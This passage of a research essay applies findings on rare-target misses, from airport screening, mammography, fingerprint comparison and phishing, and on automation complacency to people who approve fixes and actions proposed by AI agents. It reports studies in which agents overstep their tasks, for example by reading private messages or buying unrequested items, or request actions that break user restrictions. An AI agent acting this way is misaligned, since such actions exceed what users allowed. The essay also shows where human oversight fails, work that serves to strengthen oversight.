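Nobody appears to have tested how this one-sided feedback affects approvers, so the effect has to be inferred. Suppose an approver with a d′ of 2 starts with a neutral criterion and sees 1,000 proposed fixes, of which 2% are wrong. They approve about 828, including three wrong ones, and reject about 172, of which 156 were sound. About 0.4% of the fixes that run fail, a fifth of the true share of wrong proposals. An approver who judges the agent by what happens after approval will therefore think wrong fixes are even rarer than they are, because the wrong ones they rejected never run. This should make them less willing to reject fixes, so they let more wrong ones through.

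The errors the approver can see have the opposite effect. With full feedback, the approver would hear about 156 false alarms and three misses, and would have good reason to reject less often. With one-sided feedback, they would hear about the three misses and almost none of the false alarms. If people set their criterion by balancing the errors they know about, an approver with one-sided feedback should reject more often.

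But successes are much more frequent than visible misses. At ten proposals a week, the approver sees about eight fixes work every week and one fail about every eight months. A serious outage caused by an approved fix would be memorable and might make the approver more suspicious for a time, but more than 200 successes would follow before the next one. Rejecting a fix is also unpleasant, even when the rejection is right, because the outage continues and the approver has more work to do. On balance, one-sided feedback seems likely to make approvers more reluctant to reject fixes, though less so than full feedback would.

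One of the road-hazard experiments gives some support for this. Kosovicheva and colleagues told one group of drivers only when they had missed a hazard, so the drivers could tell whether a "no hazard" answer was right but learned nothing after answering "hazard". An approver who can always see whether an approved fix worked has the same information. In Song and Wolfe's analysis, this group's threshold rose by 0.23 at low prevalence, compared with 0.13 without feedback and 0.30 with full feedback. Each experiment had only 16 drivers, so the order of the three figures could be partly due to chance.

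The effect may be weaker in approvers than in those drivers, because a driver saw the message straight after answering, whereas an approver waits minutes for the service to recover. Caruso and colleagues cite research in which delayed feedback disrupted the learning that people do without noticing, but not deliberate learning. An approver can still deliberately conclude that the agent is nearly always right, and may already have heard so from colleagues. If knowing that targets are rare is enough to make people conservative, as it seems to have been for Fleck and Mitroff's observers, an approver could become conservative before seeing the outcome of any fix.

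The ethics-board experiment suggests that approvers might reject more ambiguous proposals as clearly wrong ones become rare, if they judge each proposal against the others they have seen and can't tell afterwards whether the change helped. One ambiguous proposal would be to restart a program that has run slowly for an hour when nobody knows why. When a proposal has a definite, visible outcome, such as the rollback at the online shop, the results with dots and blood cells suggest that approvers would become more reluctant to reject, or wouldn't change. The same team could therefore approve routine rollbacks with little scrutiny and reject unfamiliar changes that are just as sound.

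### When a wrong fix appears to work

Approvers can also receive false feedback. Suppose release 214 at the online shop had not changed the database format. Rolling back to release 213 would then be harmless, but also useless, because the nightly reporting job still has the orders table locked. The approver accepts the rollback at 02:16, the job finishes at 02:25, and orders go through again, so the rollback appears to have worked. The same lock may return the next night, but the approver would have to connect the two incidents to discover the mistake.

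The approver in the calculation above accepted three wrong fixes. If one of them appears to work, the visible failure rate drops from about 0.4% to about 0.25%, roughly an eighth of the true 2%. Experimenters have made people less conservative by falsely telling them that they had missed targets, so telling people that a miss was correct should make them more conservative.

A false success may also reduce sensitivity, though ordinary feedback on sound fixes probably would not. The failed wait at 02:06 came before the release and should have counted against the rollback. An approver who noticed it, went ahead, and then saw the service recover has some reason to think that an early failure in the log doesn't matter. The next time a rollback is wrong for the same reason, they may see the deciding log line and dismiss it. Some wrong fixes fail only much later. For example, adding memory can hide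 a fault that returns after ten days. By then a different engineer may be on call, and the person who approved the fix may never hear that it was wrong.

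## Trained professionals and judgments other than searching an image

On-call engineers are trained professionals, but most people in the search experiments were students or volunteers who learned the task in a few minutes and had little at stake. Training might protect against the low-prevalence effect, since professionals have seen many targets and know how much harm a miss can do. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, but the studies they compared also differed in other ways. Tests of professionals on material from their own jobs are more direct evidence.

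### Airport screeners fresh from training

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new US airport security officers. The test was part of their final evaluation after training, so they had good reason to try. They searched simulated bags for threats in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags did, and the officers got full feedback. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

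The officers detected threats better when half of the bags contained one, so their training had not removed the effect. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and their criterion was less conservative, meaning they were more willing to report a threat. The fourth block was a high-prevalence burst, and the improvement after it suggests that its influence lasted into the fifth. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the officers had had the most practice by then. But practice alone would be expected to make people better at recognising threats, not more willing to report them.

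These officers had not yet worked at a checkpoint, where real threats are much rarer than one bag in twenty. Years of screening harmless bags might strengthen the effect, or experience might weaken it, and a test of new officers cannot show which.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have the experience that the new officers lacked. They are hard to test in a laboratory, because at realistic prevalence each would have to read thousands of normal images. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe instead slipped 100 old cases into the normal work of a Boston hospital. Fifty contained a cancer, and the other fifty came from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

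The researchers added the cases over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were inserted, and none reported recognising one. The software identified a case as inserted only if a radiologist tried to file a final report calling it abnormal. Wolfe told WBUR, in *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare*, that the team's original method of inserting cases would have been a felony, because the hospital reports its medical records to the state.

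Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% of the same cancers missed in the clinic. The false-alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

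Wolfe told WBUR that the cases were skewed towards difficult ones, so the 30% does not estimate the share of cancers the hospital normally misses. Some of the cases were mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal a year or two before another mammogram revealed the cancer. The figure is also imprecise, because only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, which gave 15 misses in 50 readings. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 44%.

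The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. Other evidence suggests that radiologists do not generally perform better in laboratories. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory, and found that the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic.

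The averages reported by Evans and colleagues do not fit a pure shift in criterion, though. They work out to a criterion (c) of about −0.3 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the clinic, so the radiologists did become more conservative when cancer was rare. But d′ also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.4. If only the criterion had moved, a false alarm rate of 20% would have gone with a miss rate of about 17%, rather than the observed 30%. The rest of the increase could be chance. Or radiologists in the clinic may have searched less thoroughly or been more distracted, in which case making them more willing to report a cancer would solve only part of the problem.

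In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause about half of the misses in breast screening. He bases this on the miss rate in the clinic, which was 30%, within the 20–30% that researchers estimate for real screening, and which fell by more than half when cancer was common. His figure is a plausible guess rather than a measurement, because the researchers chose the cases, and with a different mix the clinic's miss rate might not have matched the usual estimates.

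Laboratory technicians and doctors who examine cervical smears under a microscope also search for something rare, abnormal cells. In *Prevalence of abnormalities influences cytologists' error rates in screening for cervical cancer*, Evans, Tambouret and colleagues (2011) showed photographs of cells to specialists in Boston and South Wales. Some sets had abnormalities in 50% of the photographs, and others in only 2% or 5%. When abnormalities were rare, misses rose from 17% to 30% in one group and from 27% to 42% in the other. The groups saw different photographs, so their miss rates can't be used to compare their skill. The specialists worked in a laboratory at both prevalences, so a change of setting cannot explain the increase in misses, although it might for the mammograms.

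### Why some studies of radiologists found nothing

Earlier laboratory studies seemed to show that low prevalence did not affect radiologists. In 2003, Gur and colleagues had 14 readers interpret chest X-rays, varied the prevalence of abnormalities between 2% and 28%, and found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy.

They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To calculate it, researchers ask readers to rate their confidence that each image is abnormal. The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A change in a reader's criterion, meaning how confident they must be before reporting an abnormality, does not affect the AUC.

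The ideal observer with a d′ of 2 has an AUC of about 0.92 at every prevalence, although its miss rate rises from 16% to 83% as targets become rare. So if rarity shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity, AUC should stay the same, but readers could still miss a larger share of tumours.

In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007), the same group reanalyzed the readers' confidence ratings. According to Evans and colleagues, the ratings changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in criterion. The 2003 study is therefore better evidence that radiologists' sensitivity is stable across prevalence levels than that their miss rate is.

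Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, varied how many abnormal images radiologists expected rather than how many they saw. They gave 22 experienced radiologists, in three groups, the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. The trade publication Health Imaging, in *Radiology*, reports that the researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' interpretations.

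This study also used an ROC analysis, which could have hidden a change in criterion. Half of the images were abnormal regardless of what the radiologists expected, so anyone who expected few abnormal images but kept finding them had good reason to drop that expectation. Thirty images are also too few to recreate the habits of someone who reads hundreds of normal mammograms between cancers. Still, the result is evidence that a remark about prevalence is not enough to change how well an expert reads an image. This suggests that hearing from colleagues that an agent is reliable may affect approvers less than months of watching its fixes work.

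### Targets that appear once in a thousand searches

In the phone game Airport Scanner, players look for forbidden items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Its developer gave researchers anonymous data from about 200 million searches, which included targets far rarer than those in most laboratory experiments.

*The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) compared how often players found each kind of item with how often it appeared. Of the 78 kinds, 30 appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players found these items 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches.

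Mitroff and Biggs fitted a logarithmic curve, in which

share of targets found = a + b × ln(frequency)

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. The curve accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. In a relation of this form, every tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by the same number of percentage points. It can only hold over a limited range, since the detection rate can't fall below zero or rise above 100%.

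The shape of the curve matters when an agent is very rarely wrong. If the roughly linear relation in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues continued below 1%, a drop in prevalence from 1% to 0.1% would barely change the criterion. On a logarithmic curve, that drop would reduce detections as much as a drop from 10% to 1%. The two analyses measure different things over different ranges, but only the game has much data on very rare targets. Those data suggest that people could miss a growing share of an agent's errors as its error rate falls below 1%.

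The evidence from the game has two weaknesses. The researchers did not assign the frequencies, so the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons. The frequencies are also for each kind of item, not for forbidden items in general, so a player could find forbidden items regularly and still overlook a kind that almost never came up. Players also had less chance to learn what that kind looked like, which would lower their sensitivity to it as well as their willingness to report it.

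Real searches combine both sorts of rarity. Mitroff points out that cancer may be present in up to about 1% of mammograms, while a given sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Architectural distortion, a warping of the normal pattern of breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Wrong fixes probably come in many kinds too. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is wrong and the mistakes fall evenly into ten kinds, such as blaming a new release for a database lock. An approver who sees ten proposals a week would meet each kind about once in two years, and might never have seen it before.

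### When there is nothing to search for

In all of these tasks, a person searches an image for an object or a mark. An approver judges whether a proposal as a whole is right, so it matters whether the effect also occurs when there is no image to search.

Face-matching experiments imitate identity-photo checks. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, gave observers pairs of photographs taken about a year and a half apart on average. Mismatches made up either 50% or 10% of the pairs, and observers missed a larger share of them at 10%.

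Papesh and Goldinger then tried several ways to rule out careless answers. The effect persisted when observers could correct their previous answer, when they had to say how certain they were of each decision, and when they could take a second look at the pair. Letting observers correct their answers had removed most of the effect in Fleck and Mitroff's searches for tools, so in this respect mismatched faces are more like weapons in cluttered bags. The observers seem to have looked at both faces and accepted them as the same person. Later face-matching experiments showed, though, that the effect can depend on feedback.

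Fingerprint comparison, in which an examiner decides whether two prints come from the same finger, has the same structure. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees and novices*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) asked 111 forensic science trainees and 114 untrained people to judge 100 pairs of prints each. Half of the pairs matched for some participants, while 90% matched for others, who therefore saw only 10 pairs that came from different people.

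When non-matching pairs were rare, both groups more often mistook them for matches, an error that could implicate an innocent person. Giving some participants a strategy for comparing the prints feature by feature did not prevent this, which suggests that knowing what to compare is not enough. Growns and Kukucka had earlier found that people miss matches when matches are rare and declare false ones when non-matches are rare. The trainees were still learning, so working examiners might do better.

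Phishing emails try to trick the reader into giving away information or access, and people have to recognise them from text. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) simulated a clerical job in which each participant dealt with 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, or 3, 15 or 60 per person. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, as it did in the phone game. Each person in the 1% group received only three attacks, too few to show much about that person's accuracy, so the result depends on comparing the groups.

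Software that filters out more attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, and so makes people worse at catching them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox. The filter is usually still worth having. If it makes attacks 20 times rarer, people would have to become 20 times more likely to fall for each one to cancel the benefit. But people will catch a smaller share of the attacks that get through than a test at 20% prevalence would suggest. Similarly, if an AI agent improves from one wrong fix in five to one in a hundred, its approvers could become worse at catching the wrong fixes that remain.

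### What approving a fix shares with these tasks

Approving a fix most resembles checking an identity photo or a fingerprint. In each case someone has made a claim that is usually true, and the checker usually accepts it. The target is a disagreement between the claim and the evidence, not an object the checker can point to. At the online shop, the claim is that release 214 caused the failures, and the evidence against it is the failed wait at 02:06.

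But a person comparing two faces has both in view, while an approver may have to look for the evidence first, so approval is also partly a search.

Approving an AI agent's action is like judging a possible phishing email in that the person reads a message giving reasons to go ahead while their main job competes for their attention. The clerical workers' job was to process emails, and the on-call engineer's job is to end an outage. In both cases, treating an item as suspect slows down that job.

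Screening mammograms is like approving an agent's work in that the people who do it have long experience and a miss is serious. But radiologists are more used to saying that something looks wrong. As Wolfe notes, 5–10% of screening cases may look suspicious enough to need further tests, even though only about 0.5% contain cancer. A radiologist therefore recalls many patients for every cancer found. An approver with a good agent may go for weeks without rejecting anything, which could make rejecting a fix feel more unusual than recalling a patient, although nobody has compared the two.

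Approvers also review proposals from the same agent every time, so each sound fix gives them another reason to trust the next one. By contrast, a genuine passport or a harmless email is little evidence about the next traveller or sender.

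## Checking the work of a machine that is usually right

Trust in an agent can lead to automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has been reliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) begins its account with Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable machines less and can lose track of what the machines are doing.

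Some people notice that they stop checking an AI's work once they trust it. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they examined a system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

### Two reasons to miss the same mistake

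The low-prevalence effect and complacency both predict that an approver who has seen a hundred good rollbacks will be more likely to accept a bad one. The low-prevalence effect also occurs when people search bags unaided, whereas complacency occurs only when a machine has already given an answer, which people rely on instead of doing some of their own checking. At the online shop, an approver might skip the log because the agent has already read it.

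The remedy depends on why people miss wrong fixes. If they miss them because wrong fixes are rare, showing them more wrong fixes should help. If they miss them because they rely on the agent's answer, hiding that answer until they have looked for themselves should help, even if wrong fixes stay as rare as before.

In approval work, the two causes are hard to separate because the target is the agent's own mistake. The prevalence of wrong fixes is the agent's error rate, so a more reliable agent always means rarer targets. When people search pictures with help from software, the target is in the picture and the software can be right or wrong about it, so researchers can separately set how often targets appear and how often the software is wrong.

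Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested 163 people who looked for a T among Ls, with visual noise partly obscuring the letters. A third of the pictures contained a T. One group searched without help. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter in every picture with a T and in half of the pictures without one. When there was a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Both groups read the same instructions, which did not include the circles' accuracy, so they had to learn it from experience.

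| | No circles | Circle on the T 25% of the time | Circle on the T 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses when the circle was on the T | – | 16% | 11% |
| Misses when the circle was on another letter | – | 38% | 58% |
| Misses overall | 37% | 33% | 22% |

When the more accurate circle was wrong, people missed 58% of the targets, compared with 38% when the less accurate one was wrong. Moher and colleagues reasoned that if a circle on the wrong letter automatically makes people stop searching, both groups should miss more targets. If people instead adjust to how accurate the circles are, the more accurate circle should do more harm when it is wrong. The results matched the second prediction. Overall, the more accurate circle still prevented the most misses, because it was wrong about only a quarter of the targets and its correct hints prevented more misses than its errors added.

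Even this experiment does not fully separate complacency from the low-prevalence effect. A T lay outside the circle in one picture in 12 when the circle was more accurate, and in one picture in four when it was less accurate. For someone looking for Ts outside the circle, the target was therefore rarer with the more accurate circle, and the low-prevalence effect alone would predict more misses. Trusting a machine may partly consist of having learned how rare its errors are.

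The circles were also much less reliable than a good AI agent. They appeared in half of the pictures without a T, so even the more accurate ones surrounded a T only three times in eight. People have a much better reason to stop looking when an agent is right 99 times in 100.

### Software marks on breast X-rays

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks or announces suspected findings for a human reader, usually a radiologist. US regulators require radiologists to read a mammogram without the software before looking at its marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether that order reduces misses when cancer is rare.

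Her participants were young adults with no medical training, whom she taught to recognise a few tumours. She pasted these tumours into real mammograms of healthy breasts, so that 100 of every 1,000 images contained a cancer. The software's red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of those 100 images, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

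In the main comparison, 20 people did the task in two conditions. In one, the box appeared with the image. In the other, people answered first, then saw the image again with its box, if it had one, and answered a second time. They missed 29% of cancers when the box appeared with the image and 21% when it appeared after their own search. False alarm rates did not differ significantly.

However, the software's correct marks helped less when they appeared later. People missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers when they saw the box at once and 11% when they saw it later. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided there was no cancer sometimes stuck with that decision. An approver who has settled on a diagnosis could dismiss a correct proposal in the same way.

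These figures also allow a rough estimate of what share of cancers people missed when the software marked them wrongly or not at all. The estimate is about 64% if the overall rate of 29% counts every cancer equally, and about 40% if that rate is the plain average of the three kinds of cancer image.

| | Box shown at once | Box shown after own search |
|---|---|---|
| Misses when the box was on the cancer | 6% | 11% |
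| Misses when the box was elsewhere or absent (calculated) | about 40% or 64% | about 26% or 36% |
| Misses overall | 29% | 21% |

By either calculation, people missed several times as many cancers when the software failed as when it was right. The order made no significant difference for cancers without a box. Surprisingly, the improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place.

The result may be less useful for approvers because people answered only "present" or "absent" and never pointed to the cancer. Someone who had overlooked it and then saw a box on healthy tissue could switch to "present", and the experiment would count that as correct. Kunar acknowledges that some "present" answers may have been of this kind, and thinks people often assumed that the software had found something they had missed. People took about half a second on average to give their second answer,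 compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they were not carefully searching the image again.

If that is right, a wrong mark reduced misses by pushing people towards reporting a cancer. A wrong fix from an agent pushes the approver the other way, towards approving it. So the experiment does not show that approvers would miss fewer wrong fixes if they made their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's proposal. They might miss fewer because they would have read the log, but that would be a different mechanism.

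Making people search first may also make them search less thoroughly. Du-Crow and colleagues, whose work Kunar describes, tracked people's eyes and found that they covered less of an image when they knew the software would check it afterwards. In Kunar's experiment, searching first did not make the combined result worse than showing the box at once. But she did not include a group without software, so the first search could still have been less thorough than an unaided one.

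In another experiment, Kunar let people choose whether to see the box after their first answer, and they asked for it on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the box always appeared at once, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. People may leave optional help unused, in which case it can't improve their answers or mislead them.

A machine's mistakes appear to do more harm when the targets people are searching for are rare. Kunar reports that Drew and colleagues found this in 2020 for misplaced marks made by detection software. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) also describes earlier experiments in which people given wrong software output missed more cancers than people working without the software. In those cases, the software's errors therefore add to the misses caused by cancer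 being rare.

Nearly all of these participants were students. Evidence on professionals is more limited but consistent with these results. Kunar and Watson cite a study in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities outside the areas that the software had marked, and another in which more experienced readers relied on the marks less. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites a large comparison of screening mammograms in which CAD did not improve radiologists' performance. This may be because losses on the cases the software gets wrong roughly cancel the gains on those it gets right, although poor software could also explain it.

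### Warning people that the software makes mistakes

The easiest remedy for complacency is to tell people the machine can be wrong. Kunar and Watson tried this in three experiments, each with about 40 people. Half read a message about the software's benefits and half read a warning about its drawbacks.

In the first experiment, half of the images contained a mass. The warning was mild, stating that using the marks incorrectly was likely to make people miss a cancer. It made no significant difference to misses or false alarms.

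The second experiment had the same prevalence but a much stronger message. One group was told that the marks were often incorrect and that they should ignore them, while the other was told that the marks were accurate and asked to use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over wrongly marked healthy images. The warning did not make them miss more of the correctly marked cancers. Even so, the warned group did better when the marks were right than when they were wrong.

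In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer. The same strong warning still reduced false alarms, but it no longer significantly reduced misses. The evidence that it reduced misses at 50% prevalence had been modest, and with 20 people in each group and 20 wrongly marked cancers per person, the third experiment could have missed a small benefit. The comparison group had read a recommendation to use the software, so the warning might have made less difference compared with a group that had read nothing.

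A banner saying that an AI agent can make mistakes resembles the mild warning, which had no effect on misses or false alarms. The stronger warning would have no obvious use at low prevalence. It stopped people from believing the software's false alarms, but an agent proposing a fix does not raise a false alarm about that fix. An approver needs to avoid misses, which the stronger warning did not reduce when targets were rare.

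### Text messages in place of marks

A red box draws the eye, so people might follow it even when they don't trust it. To test whether people's reliance on the software depends on the box catching their eye, Patterson and Kunar replaced it with a short message beside the mammogram. In four experiments with 152 people in total, each person saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software reported a cancer in 20 of those 30 and in 90 of the 270 healthy ones.

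The message was definite ("Cancer Present") in two experiments and tentative ("Cancer Likely") in the other two. When the software found nothing, people saw either no message or an explicit one, such as "Cancer Absent", depending on the experiment.

People still relied on the software too much. Averaged over the four experiments, they missed more cancers when the software had not reported one, and raised more false alarms when it had wrongly reported one. The gap in misses was larger when every image had a message. Overall, people missed the fewest cancers when the software gave the definite message, and only for suspect images, with no significant difference in false alarms.

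In the experiment where the tentative message "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspect images, people missed more of the cancers the software had flagged than of those it had not. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this. The fourth experiment, which used similar wording on every image, did not show the same pattern.

In these experiments, only 20 of the software's 110 alarms were correct, but 180 of its 190 all-clears were. The all-clears are therefore more like the output of a reliable agent, whose proposed fix is in effect a statement that the fix is sound. An approver gets that statement with every proposal, like the people who saw a message on every image, and those people missed more cancers. This suggests that a line such as "verified safe" on every proposal could do harm. It is only an analogy, though, because the software's all-clears were wrong about 5% of the time and came without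 any explanation or evidence to check.

### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

Experiments with AI agents are closer to approval work, because people judge a piece of work instead of searching an image. In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people who could program in Python completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. For each task, the agent wrote a function straight into the file, and the participant could read it, run it, change it or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

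The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce. In two tasks the code was right. In two it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. In the other two, a visible defect made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

In one task, the function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

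Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%), excluding one attempt with no usable result. Some defects were much harder to find than others, and the share of participants who fixed them ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the refund task. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

Almost everyone did some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. The records show where the 43 failures occurred:

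| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant never produced evidence that could expose the defect | 34 |
| The participant produced such evidence but did not recognise what it meant | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

So in about four in five failures, the participant never saw anything that showed the defect. In the rollback at the online shop, the equivalent would be an approver who read the agent's explanation, and perhaps looked at the graph of failed orders, but never checked when the failures began. A smaller number saw the evidence but misread it, like an approver who sees the failed wait at 02:06 and doesn't realise it matters. The four who recognised the defect but could not fix it would have succeeded as approvers, since an approver only has to reject the action.

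Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a defect also meant spending time repairing it, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the ones they missed. Still, the difference is consistent with people stopping early when nothing seemed wrong.

The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced programmers. On-call engineers are probably closest to the advanced group, which still left more than four in ten unfixed. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

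Participants had some sense of how hard they had worked. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught, by nearly a point on a five-point scale. Their confidence in the result was a much poorer guide. Asking approvers what they checked may therefore tell a team more than asking "are you sure?", though the experiment tested neither question as a safeguard.

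### What a visible failure does to the next check

In the simplest comparison, there is no sign that a visible failure made participants less complacent. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible defect in the same round and 40% of those that came after one. If complacency grows when a machine does well, a visible failure should have reduced it.

However, a single success may be enough to undo the effect of a failure. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after the failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These counts add up to 13 of 35, one fewer than the 40% figure implies.

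Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the finding suggestive. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the tasks differed so much in difficulty that an unlucky assignment could produce a large gap. The gap remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people that adjustment cannot remove the doubt. If the decay is real, an agent's occasional obvious mistakes will do little to keep approvers alert, because many good proposals will follow each one.

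Performance improved more clearly between the two halves of the session, with participants fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done in fuller tests. They did not check more often in the second half, but more of their checks addressed the task's requirements and they understood the results better. Practice could explain the improvement, and so could an expectation of more defects. After failing a task they had felt sure of, one participant said there might be a trap in the questions and then checked more thoroughly.

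### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

In two other experiments from 2026, people had to allow or deny requests from an agent, as an approver does.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. Six were safe and six broke a restriction set by the user. For example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, which sounds harmless, but a few steps earlier it copied the raw invoices into that file. The reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request to that earlier step.

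Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the original restriction and a complete chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth gave the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps in a statement of what the action would do. The sensitivity and criterion below are rough estimates from the group totals, with an unsafe request as the target.

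| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Full log | 33% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| Statement of consequences | 24% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 s |

With the plainest screen, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Their criterion was conservative in the sense used in search studies, meaning that they leaned towards approving. Half of the requests were unsafe, so rarity gave them no reason to lean that way.

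More information improved sensitivity and moved the criterion towards neutral, but the median decision took about twice as long with the statement of consequences as with the short description, and people rejected a few more safe requests. The advantage of the statement over the full log is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With 20 people per screen, they could not rule out that only the amount of information mattered.

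The statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind whether they saw the log or the statement. The statement came from a separate program that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent. An agent that had misunderstood the situation would repeat the misunderstanding in its own summary.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people without a software background who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which were needed for the tasks the person had set. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

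Each of the 113 participants used one of three systems. The first had them approve or deny each action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and asked about the rest. In the third, participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Participants approved 40% of the overreach requests they saw when they reviewed every action, 46% when the AI model screened actions first and 67% when they had written rules.

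Writing rules did not protect people, because most of the rules postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then usually approved when asked. The 67% slightly overstates the effect, since people who had chosen "never" for an action were not asked about it, which left a more permissive group to answer. But even counting the actions their rules blocked, the rule-writers let through 60% of all overreach, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action.

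Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but under each system, at least 84% of the people who saw that request approved it. Far fewer approved a public post saying the user was travelling. A wrong fix that takes down a shop is a clearer error than an unrequested phone call, so these approval rates are a poor guide to how many wrong fixes an engineer would approve.

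### How common the bad cases were

These three experiments leave one part of the problem almost untouched, because bad cases were common in all of them.

| Experiment | Bad cases among those people judged | Bad cases that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 of 6 tasks (33%) | 61% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 of 18 requests (39%) | 40% |
| Yan, AI model screens actions first | 7 of 10 requests (70%) | 46% |
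| Yan, user writes rules | 5.7 of 10.9 requests on average (52%) | 67% of those shown |
| Hossain and colleagues, four screens | 6 of 12 requests (50%) | 24–55% |

Four of the six programming tasks contained a defect, if visible defects are counted as well. With an agent that is wrong once in a hundred proposals, bad cases would be at least 33 times rarer than in any row of this table.

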